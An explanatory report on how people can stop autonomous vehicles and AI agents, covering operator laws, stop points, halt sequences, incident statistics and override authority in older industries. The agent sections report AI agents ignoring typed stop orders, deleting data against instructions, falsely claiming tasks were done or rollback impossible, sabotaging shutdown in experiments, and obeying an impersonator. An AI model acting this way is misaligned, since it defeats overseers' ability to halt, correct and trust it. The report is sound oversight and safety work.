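In the United States, labour unions and driverless-vehicle companies have fought over whether a self-driving truck or taxi must carry a human operator. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). He vetoed a second bill in 2024, according to CCJ's *California lawmaker makes third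 attempt to limit driverless truck operations in state* (2025).

Unions argue that having someone in the cab is safer because that person can act at once. In a statement on the New York State Senate website, supporters of an operator requirement in New York argued that an operator can easily prevent harmful errors and that driverless trucks invite cyberattacks. An operator with mechanical controls could still steer and brake if the truck lost its network connection, and would not have to divide their attention among a thousand other trucks. After a breakdown, the operator could warn other traffic and talk to the police.

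The unions also want to protect jobs. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Embracing the future* treats protecting jobs as the real purpose of the bills. That may be true for some supporters, but their motives do not determine whether an operator makes a truck safer.

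The companies reply that driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). If the software drives better than a person, putting a person in the cab adds little on an ordinary mile and removes much of the saving that would put more of these trucks on the road. The operator may also react too slowly. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 145 metres if the operator needs five seconds to understand the problem and take over. People who have watched a reliable machine for hours may need longer.

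Newsom based his case on regulation. His veto message, quoted in Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*, pointed out that the state's motor vehicle agency monitors these vehicles and can suspend or revoke permits. The agency can use that power to take an unsafe fleet off the road, but this doesn't help a police officer dealing with one stopped truck.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. An operator can do little in the last few seconds before a crash, when the software has to handle the situation, but much more in the hour after a truck has stopped. The companies' own evidence supports the second point. They opposed a proposal for technicians to reach any incident within 10 minutes, arguing that a vehicle on a highway "may not be reachable within an hour". A truck on such a road must therefore either be able to stop somewhere safe for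 an hour or carry someone who can deal with the incident.

Neither side has won. The third California bill, AB 33, covered only deliveries to homes and businesses. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, according to Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025), but LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that the Senate moved it to its inactive file in September 2025. *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (Revere Journal, 2025) describes a broader Massachusetts bill that would require an operator in every autonomous vehicle, including taxis.

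The unions have been better at blocking bills than at passing them. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) counted at least eight states where bills to expand driverless vehicles had stalled by May 2026.

California lifted its ban on testing heavy self-driving trucks in April 2026 and gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that those permits still require a safety driver behind the wheel. The Teamsters, a union representing many truck drivers, sued on 5 August to have the rules repealed. Their case is mainly procedural. They argue that the state did not properly study the economic effects or weigh the risk to other road users.

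A newer California bill, SB 1246, regulates response times rather than requiring an operator in each vehicle. The March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), required a technician to reach the scene within 10 minutes of an accident or a first responder's request. The company had to clear a blocked lane within 5 minutes if the car could still drive, and within 30 if it needed a tow truck or field crew. Robotaxi companies also needed at least one remote worker for every three vehicles.

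That ratio would have been extremely expensive. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000, it would require 1,000 people on duty at a time, compared with about 70 in February 2026. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the bill treated staff who drive a car remotely and staff who only advise it as if they did the same work. The criticism is fair, since a remote driver needs to give one car full attention and an adviser does not. Limiting how long a request may wait would address the overload more directly and let the company decide how many people it needs.

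Legislators later softened the requirement for technicians. According to CalMatters, the amended bill would require the motor vehicle department to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028. Senator Dave Cortese's office announced in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that the bill had passed, and urged Newsom to sign it. An operator in California should check whether he signed it.

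### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a human "technical supervisor", who may work remotely and look after several vehicles. When a vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving.

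The Act also requires a vehicle that loses its radio link to the supervisor to put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest place possible and turning on its hazard lights. The supervisor must then contact the passengers promptly. A car that stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road, as some did in Wuhan, would meet the stopping requirement only if it could not have reached anywhere safer.

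The vehicle's keeper, not its manufacturer, has to make sure someone does the supervisor's job. A bus company that buys driverless buses could therefore use its own staff, which keeps the decision to halt with the deployer. But the supervisor can't push a bus off a crossing, and a widespread fault could overload supervisors in Germany as easily as remote assistants in California.

### Machines that stop first and then call someone

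In many cases the best arrangement is for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. The automatic stop deals with harm that happens within seconds, so the person only has to respond before the stopped machine becomes unsafe. If a hospital robot halts on contact and then waits against a corridor wall, a technician 25 minutes away may be close enough, but the hospital still needs someone nearby if the robot stops where it blocks a doorway.

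So the value of an automatic stop depends on where and how the machine stops. Smith has argued for four years that the main industry standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for a minimal-risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that requires a person to be ready to take over.

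For software, stopping is often the safer default. Control Room refuses all requests from the jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This works well for research, where interrupting a job mostly wastes time and money. The same rule could be dangerous for an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation, because a fault in the stopping system would shut off the air. When such an agent stops, the ventilation should switch to a simple fixed setting.

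An automatic stop also has to detect the fault. A bump sensor detects contact, and a spending limit blocks an order for 40 cartons if the total exceeds the limit. Neither would detect an agent that orders the wrong size of glove every week at the usual price. More sensitive triggers catch more faults but cause more false callouts, so the deployer should estimate the number of callouts before deciding how many people will answer them.

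The table assumes that the deployer has measured the response times in a test rather than taken them from a vendor's brochure. Many sites will need more than one of these arrangements, because the same agent can cause both fast and slow harms.

| Arrangement | Situations that favour it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Harm arrives in seconds, a sensor or simple rule can detect the fault, and the stopped system stays safe | Faults it cannot detect; stops that cause harm themselves |
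| Remote staff | The fault needs expert knowledge or shows only across many sites, and the site can safely wait out a lost connection | Network failure; many sites calling at once |
| On-call responder shared by nearby sites | Someone must handle the equipment, but the harm takes hours or the stopped system stays safe until they arrive | Blocked roads; one fault at several sites |
| Cross-trained existing staff | Harm takes minutes, the halt is simple, and people already work there whenever the agent runs | Other urgent duties; lack of practice |
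| Dedicated on-site overseer | Serious harm takes minutes, and stopping it needs skill or full attention | Inattention during long quiet periods; gaps in cover |
| Fewer powers for the agent, or no agent | Serious harm would arrive before any responder could act | Pressure to restore the powers for convenience |

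## Finding the points where the agent can be stopped

An on-site overseer can halt an agent only where she has a working control, such as the stop button on a delivery robot's casing. A software agent has no physical body to hold a button, and its parts often run on machines owned by different firms. The deployer therefore has to work out in advance where the agent can be halted and what would keep running afterwards.

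### The six stop points

The harness, which turns the model's output into actions, is ordinary software. As Perez points out, measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. He lists six places where someone could intervene, and the last column of the table applies his list to a typical deployer.

| Stop point | Who usually controls it | What stopping there achieves | What can keep running | Can the deployer hold it without the vendor? |
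|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | No new output | Instructions already issued | Only if it runs the model itself |
| Tool interfaces | The deployer | The agent loses a service, such as the supplier's site | The harness, which may retry or find another route | Yes, for accounts and connections it administers |
| The harness's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The harness stops | Orders already sent, or a copy of the harness started elsewhere | Yes, if it runs the server or rents it in its own name |
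| The model's servers | The model's developer | The model stops answering requests | The harness, with actions already under way | Only if it runs the model itself |
| The compute hardware | The chip maker or a regulator | The model's operator cannot obtain processors | Processors the operator already has | No |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | The equipment shuts down | Anything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Yes, for equipment on its own premises |

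The hospital that uses the supply agent can probably control only one or two of these. If the vendor runs the harness on its own servers, the hospital controls only the tool interfaces. If the hospital runs the harness, it can also shut down that server. It could control the model and the model's servers as well by running a model on its own computers, but few hospitals have the staff for that.

Tool interfaces are therefore the most important place for most deployers to stop an agent, but it is easy to miss some of them. Suppose the buyer suspends the agent's login at the supplier. If the agent also has an email account, it may work around the failed login by emailing its order to the supplier's sales desk. To prevent this, she needs a list of every account, connection and machine the agent can use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends a full inventory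 of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This advice is for vendors that must comply with European law, but an overseer needs the same inventory.

The hospital can make these interfaces easier to close by giving the agent its own accounts, so that revoking the agent's access doesn't lock the buyer out too. It can also route the agent's connections through one gateway that the hospital controls, so that she can cut them in one place. Services may otherwise struggle to tell the agent from a person. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifying details that a website could check, and that six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

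An agent that other parties can control may also stop when nobody on site wants it to. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A deployer whose agent depended on one of them lost that model for up to 19 days because of a dispute that did not involve the deployer.

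Such a stop can also be hard to recognise. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents in a live laboratory. One agent ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked it about a jailed Hong Kong publisher, the reply broke off partway with the message "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model provider's handling of politically sensitive subjects, but the person using the agent saw only an unfinished task.

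### What people could do when software agents went wrong

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers and control through a messaging app. Yue explained that the instruction to wait had disappeared during context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shortened version, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

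Yue, who was away from the computer, typed two differently worded orders to stop, but the deletions continued. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

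The harness's server was a good stop point for Yue because she owned the computer and could reach it. If a vendor had run the harness in a data centre, she could not have got to the machine. Withdrawing the agent's access to her email may have been quicker, since many email services let account holders do this on a settings page, which she could have opened on her phone. People tend to use the control they already know in an emergency, so an overseer should learn the quickest one beforehand.

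In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building, although he had told it to change nothing. He had no chance to intervene because he learned of the deletion only afterwards, when halting the agent could no longer save the data. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he reported publicly at the time that he tried one anyway and recovered the database. He was able to do so because the recovery system still worked after the agent's mistake and because he didn't rely on the agent's claim.

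Hugging Face, by contrast, could stop the July 2026 intrusion before its source was known because, as Perez notes, it had its own defences.

Some faults do not look like emergencies. In one laboratory test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked two agents to relay each other's messages. The exchange used up the owner's computing resources for more than a week before the owner stepped in. The owner could have ended it on the first day, but nothing limited the agents' running time or alerted the owner to the waste.

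### Why a typed request is not a control

Yue's messages failed because stopping the agent depended on how the model handled them. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, and the model may misread it or give more weight to finishing the task. In some systems, the message may wait in a queue until the current job ends. Revoking a password has the same effect whatever the model produces.

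Firmer wording does not reliably solve the problem. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so they could finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved this instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that is supposed to outrank anything a user types, most models became more likely to resist.

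These tests were artificial and don't show that resistance is common in ordinary use. In a set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases. Perez found only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 incidents he studied. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. But an overseer doesn't need to know how often models resist if her control works without their cooperation.

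An agent's statement that it has stopped is also poor evidence that it has. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent named Ash said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, yet it answered whenever someone new wrote to it. Ash had no function for blocking incoming messages, so its statement changed nothing in the software.

Typed requests do sometimes work. Under pressure from a researcher, the same agent had spent over an hour agreeing to leave a chat server, and one message from its owner reversed this at once. An overseer may as well type "stop" while opening the account settings, as long as she doesn't wait to see whether it works.

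Agents can also be too willing to obey. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash changed his display name to "Chris", the owner's name. In their existing channel, Ash checked his permanent user ID and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted him as the owner and followed his instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and hand over administrative access.

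Something must therefore check who sent a stop command and whether that person is allowed to give it. Without this check, a rival or a prankster could shut down the hospital's ordering. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but they acknowledge that this works only on platforms that have such IDs. It also leaves this check to the model. Perez argues that the check should happen outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether a valid command applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the command. The hospital already has such a mechanism if the buyer must log in to the supplier's site as an administrator to suspend the agent.

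Authentication can delay a stop. In Dallas, a request for identification reportedly lengthened the deputy's wait for control of the Waymo car. The hospital can avoid most of this delay by setting up the overseer's access in advance and by asking for less proof when the action is easy to undo. Anyone on a ward could be allowed to press a delivery robot's stop button, because a mistaken press delays the robot by only a few minutes. Restarting the robot, deleting its files or changing its administrator should require a login. Ash's most damaging mistake was to let the same unverified person do all of these things. The next section discusses who should have the authority to take each action.

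### Kinds of stop

Engineers who design industrial machines distinguish several ways of stopping them. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1, as Perez summarises it, defines a category 0 stop as cutting power immediately and a category 1 stop as bringing the machine to rest under control, then cutting power. A circular saw that coasts for ten seconds after losing power may be safer with a category 1 stop, because its motor can brake the blade.

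A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, and it must override all the machine's other functions, so a running program must not be able to ignore the button. The stop does not have to cut power suddenly, so on the saw, pressing the button could start the controlled braking.

Even a simple machine may need more than one kind of stop. Some escalators have a glide stop, which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders keep their balance. Their emergency stop acts at once and may make people fall. That risk is worth taking when a rider's clothing is caught in the steps, but not when a technician wants to inspect a handrail.

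In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance. If an operator cuts power to a cooling pump while a reaction is producing heat, the reaction may run out of control, burst a vessel or release toxic gas. Operators therefore follow a written shutdown sequence. If they miss a problem, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state, and relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. In a common design, the automatic system also acts when it loses power or signal.

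The automatic shutdown system can itself become a target. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that perform the safety shutdown, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent's stop mechanism also needs protection from tampering, so the agent should not have permission to edit the settings used to stop it.

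Software agents can also do harm when they stop abruptly. Suppose the hospital has an agent that pays 200 supplier invoices in a batch, and someone switches off its server halfway through. The bank may have made the 101st payment before the agent recorded it, so whoever finishes the batch may pay that invoice twice. A controlled stop would let the agent finish and record the current payment but not start another. An abrupt stop is better when the next action would do more damage than an interrupted one. If the agent were paying a fraudster, for example, the buyer should cut it off immediately and sort out the records later.

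Sometimes an operator can turn off only the AI. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a control that deactivates the AI component while the rest of the system stays available. One of its examples is a Baidu self-driving minibus with a staff member on board who can switch it to manual driving by braking. The Wuhan robotaxis carried no one who could do this. CSIRO warns that switching back and forth may cause trouble in systems that must respond almost instantly, and that performance after the switch depends heavily on the non-AI parts. The hospital's old ordering screen must therefore still work.

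### A halt sequence for a software agent

None of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed sets out the order of steps for stopping an agent. The sequence below is based on how partial stops fail. It suits an agent like the hospital's, which works through accounts and messages.

1. **Block new actions.** The buyer pauses the agent if it has a working pause control. If it has none, or if the control does not respond within seconds, she suspends the agent's accounts, starting with the one that is doing the damage.

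2. **Revoke the credentials.** A restart may clear a pause, and someone could start the harness again on another server. Without valid credentials, it still can't place an order. The buyer should work through the whole inventory and end any open sessions too, because some services keep a session alive after a password change. She will need her own login for the remaining steps.

3. **Cancel queued work.** This includes scheduled orders, unsent emails and timers that would wake the agent. By default, OpenClaw prompts its agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention, and it can also run jobs at set times. In the laboratory trial, Shapira and colleagues found that routine requests had left two endless loops and one indefinitely repeating job on the owner's server. The agent had reported success each time and moved on.

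4. **Save the logs.** The buyer or a technician copies them to a place where the agent cannot write, before anyone shuts down the server. Cutting the power first may corrupt the records that would explain what went wrong. Logs on the agent's own machine need particular care, because some agents can edit the files there. Those in the laboratory trial could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

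5. **List the completed effects.** This list should come from the services the agent used, such as the supplier's order history, the sent-mail folder and the bank statement. The agent's own account is unreliable. In several of the laboratory cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The product may not offer a good alternative either, since Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of their 30 agents provided no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reached a limit.

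6. **Reverse what can be reversed.** The buyer cancels the 40 cartons, restores altered stock records from a backup and phones anyone who received a wrong message. Some effects will remain, because a recipient may already have acted on an email.

7. **Confirm that nothing has restarted.** Watching the agent for an hour would catch a job that runs every 30 minutes, but not one that runs every Monday. The buyer therefore has to read the list of scheduled jobs as well. She should also check the supplier's site for attempts to use the revoked login, which would show that a copy of the harness is still running somewhere.

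The first two steps may take only a few minutes if the buyer has the inventory and the right logins. The others could take the rest of the day and may need a technician. The order of the steps also depends on the danger. If an agent is controlling a machine that is about to injure someone, the overseer should press the emergency stop first and accept the loss of some logs.

A deployer can make the sixth step easier before anything goes wrong. Perez proposes a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay gives an authorised person time to intervene in actions that could do serious harm. A delay matters little for gloves that the wards need next week, but could be dangerous for an urgent blood order. Perez also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent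 cannot access them, and testing that staff can restore them.

### How often the means to stop an agent are missing

Perez's incident study also examined how often the means to stop a system were missing. He took 1,480 incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models from rival companies independently classified the rest, using questions he had fixed beforehand about what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

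Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. Perez counted only stops that interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not qualify. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as unstopped. Of the 241 incidents that were stopped, a technical cutoff inside the system ended only 32. Companies, platforms, courts and regulators stopped the rest.

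Perez classed 120 of the incidents as involving agentic systems, meaning those that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Something stopped the system in 38 of these incidents, or about 32 percent. In 35 of the other 82, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist in practice. Thirty of these lacked the technical means, and five lacked the legal authority.

By subtraction, somebody could have stopped the system in the other 47 cases but did not. Missing technology was the main reason that stops did not exist, but unused stops were somewhat more common than missing ones, so a deployer that installs a control has dealt with only part of the problem.

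The evidence on software agents is limited, because only six of the 30 agentic cases without the technical means involved them. Of the rest, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system.

The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. They often disagreed over whether a stop had been available but unused or had never existed, the distinction behind the figures of 47 and 35. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had set in advance or by his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. The database also misses most cases in which a prompt stop prevented harm, because they rarely make the news.

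Across all kinds of AI, the study found the opposite. In 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but did not exist, Perez judged that legal authority was missing, not technology. This is partly because he treated deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem, so the overall figure is a poor guide for someone choosing a purchasing agent or a delivery robot.

Product documents indicate more directly what a buyer will find. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They did not test whether the other agents' documented stops worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the index as a snapshot, so any of these products may have gained or lost a control since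 the end of 2025.

A deployer may still be able to stop an agent when the product has no documented way to do so. n8n's agent harness is open source, so a hospital could run it on its own server and shut that server down. HubSpot runs Breeze on its own platform, where users decide which tools an agent may use and whether its actions need approval. A hospital using Breeze could try to halt an agent by removing its permissions, but it would first have to find out whether the change affects a task already running.

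## Giving the person on site authority to stop the agent

A hospital buyer who can suspend the supply agent's login may still hesitate. Her manager may object, the vendor may insist that the agent is working, and if she is wrong she will have interrupted ordering for nothing. She needs override authority, the recognised right to correct or halt the agent even over the objections of a manager or the vendor. Shipping, aviation, offshore drilling and oil refining have given someone on site a written right of this kind.

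### Who may stop work in older industries

The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* requires each shipping company to state clearly that a ship's master has "overriding authority" over safety and pollution decisions. The company must also appoint someone ashore with direct access to its top managers, so the crew can reach them without going through the rest of the office. The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the code in 1993, and it became mandatory in 1998.

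The 2002 text of *SOLAS Chapter V*, the navigation chapter of the main treaty on safety at sea, bars the owner, the charterer, the company and anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the ship's master judges necessary for safe navigation and protection of the marine environment. A later version, reproduced by shipinspection.eu, refers to "safety of life at sea". Both versions leave the decision to the master's professional judgement, so if the master turns back because of a storm, an owner who thinks it will pass cannot overrule that decision.

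Pilots have similar powers. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), makes the pilot the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and must send a written report only if the regulator asks for one. *Who's the Boss*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, describes this as advance permission to break the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also gives airline captains full control over other crew members during flight, "without limitation".

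An offshore platform has many crews doing different jobs, and the only person who sees a danger may be a contractor's newest worker. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (April 2013) therefore introduced two powers on US platforms. Under the current rule in the eCFR, stop work authority lets anyone stop work that threatens death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. People who receive the order must comply immediately, while the person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops safely. Ultimate work authority belongs to one named person, who decides when work may resume. Everyone on the platform must know who that is at all times, including when the role passes to someone else.

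California's refinery rule gives ordinary workers less power. It followed an August 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery that endangered 19 workers and led some 15,000 residents to seek medical attention (Wilson, 2020, *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries*). Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, cites a federal finding that managers had not acted on five reports in which Chevron's own experts recommended ways to prevent the corrosion that destroyed the pipe.

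The rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, lets any employee, including a contractor's, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend shutting down a unit because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown. Perez points out that US federal law gives an ordinary worker only the right to refuse dangerous work, so the right to recommend a shutdown goes further. But Chevron's managers had already ignored good recommendations, so the operator's power to order a shutdown is probably more valuable.

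In 2019, the oil industry sued over parts of California's refinery regulations, and a *Settlement Agreement* (2025) resolved the litigation. The amendments proposed in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) leave the stop-work provisions unchanged.

| Setting | Who may stop | Grounds | Who cannot block the stop | Protection afterwards | Who may restart |
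|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | The master | Professional judgement about safety or pollution | Owner, charterer, company or anyone else | Written statement of the authority, but no explicit ban on reprisals | The master; no separate rule |
| Aircraft | The pilot in command | The pilot's judgement; an emergency, if it means breaking a rule | Anyone else aboard | Permission to break flight rules in an emergency | The pilot; no separate rule |
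| US offshore platform | Anyone working there | Risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | Anyone who receives the order | Explicit ban on reprisals | The person with ultimate work authority, who must record the decision |
| California refinery | The operator in charge; others may recommend | A process safety hazard | The rule requires nobody's consent | Written records and anonymous hazard reports | Nobody named, but a safety review must come first |

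Under these rules, none of the four industries makes the person on site wait for approval from head office or the equipment's manufacturer. The rules do not show how often people use their powers or how many accidents this prevents.

### Stopping too late and stopping for nothing

Anyone may stop an escalator, but no rider did when Steven McCluskey was trapped by one at the station in Somerville, near Boston, in February 2026. Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

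The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are not enough to prove it. The slower response to McCluskey's fall may have been due to the hour, shortly before five in the morning, and people had since learned about the button from news of his death. Still, reminders take little effort, and a hospital that gives its staff the right to stop a delivery robot should tell them so more than once.

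Needless stops also do harm. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The British rail operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

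Railways have reduced the harm by changing what the alarm does. On current British trains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. This works only if the passengers know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common ten years later, about 100 passengers got themselves off a train after a similar failure. So if a nurse can only recommend that the hospital halt its supply agent, the overseer has to answer her quickly.

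A deployer can estimate how cautious the overseer should be. Suppose that a needless halt costs the hospital $500 in staff time, that a run of faulty orders costs $20,000, and that a halt would prevent the whole loss. The halt is worthwhile if:

chance that the fault is real × $20,000 > $500

The buyer should therefore halt the agent whenever she thinks the chance of a real fault is above 2.5 percent, because the hospital breaks even if only one halt in 40 catches a real fault. Halting an agent that controls ventilation might do far more harm, so she would need stronger evidence before halting it.

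### Blame without control

Few people will halt an agent on a 2.5 percent chance if they expect a reprimand for every false alarm. They may also fear being blamed for letting the harm happen while they were in charge.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. That person shields the system and its makers, much as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside. Elish and Tim Hwang use a related term, "liability sponge", for someone who absorbs legal responsibility in the same way. Perez notes that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price have adopted the term "liability sponge". They warn that designers may gain from putting a person nominally in charge who cannot intervene.

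A hospital can easily create such a position by accident. Suppose it names the buyer as overseer but gives her a login that only displays orders. When 40 cartons of gloves arrive, whoever writes the incident report will record that the overseer failed to intervene. The vendor and the manager who bought the agent will keep their reputations, and nobody will fix the login. To avoid this, the hospital should list each harm the overseer will answer for, along with the control she would use to prevent it. If there is no such control, the person who decided to run the agent without one is responsible for that harm.

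Of the four industries' rules, only the offshore rule expressly says people can stop work "without fear of reprisal". California's stop-work clause relies more on paperwork. Refineries must record every shutdown an operator orders on safety grounds and every recommendation to shut down. They must also accept anonymous hazard reports from employees and answer written reports within 30 days. If a manager rejects a recommendation and an accident follows, the record shows who knew about the danger and who chose to continue.

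California also requires refineries to assess whether their incentive schemes discourage people from reporting hazards. A hospital that paid its purchasing manager a bonus for keeping the agent running would discourage the manager from reporting problems with it.

Protection should have limits, just as a pilot has final authority over the aircraft but is also "directly responsible" for it. The hospital should protect an overseer who halts the agent in good faith, but not one who does it to spite a colleague. It should judge an honest overseer's decision by what she could see at the time, regardless of what the agent turns out to have been doing.

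### Who may restart

Stopping on weak evidence is reasonable only if restarting requires better evidence. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. According to Perez, US regulators set no date for its return. They lifted the ban in November 2020 with an order requiring specific fixes to each aircraft before it could fly. They did not make the return depend on completing the accident investigation. A deployer can likewise restart an agent once someone has shown that the particular danger is gone, even if some questions remain open.

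The offshore rule leaves the decision to restart with someone on the platform. That matters for AI agents because a vendor's engineer who sees an idle agent on a dashboard may want to restart it without knowing why the hospital stopped it. After an unplanned shutdown, California's refineries must carry out a safety review before they bring hazardous materials back into the process. The review checks that the equipment works and that effective procedures are in place, and it must involve an employee who currently works in the unit. For the supply agent, the equivalent employee would be a buyer who knows which orders the staff placed by hand during the halt, since the agent might otherwise place them again.

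Someone also has to look after a stopped system until it restarts. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, with no way of knowing that this would release the brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

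A night technician at the hospital could make a smaller mistake of the same kind if she found the agent's account suspended, assumed this was a fault, and restored it. The hospital could prevent this by noting on the account who suspended it and who has sole authority to restore it.

Silence from the vendor should not count as permission to restart the agent. Victorian railways warned drivers of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal.

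### Where the comparison with ships and escalators fails

An agent's faults are harder to see than a trapped rider or a rising storm. Perez writes that agents in realistic tests commonly fail by drift, taking one small, sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line. An overseer who waits for an obvious emergency will act too late, so her triggers for stopping the agent should include patterns, such as several small discrepancies in a week. Software can help her find these patterns. In one study Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

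Physical industries have trouble with hidden faults too. In 2014, operators at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensate, and a toxic gas release killed four workers. A pressure gauge has no part in running the plant, but an overseer often learns what an AI agent has done from the agent's own account. The overseer should be able to halt the agent because its account doesn't match the supplier's, without first working out which is right.

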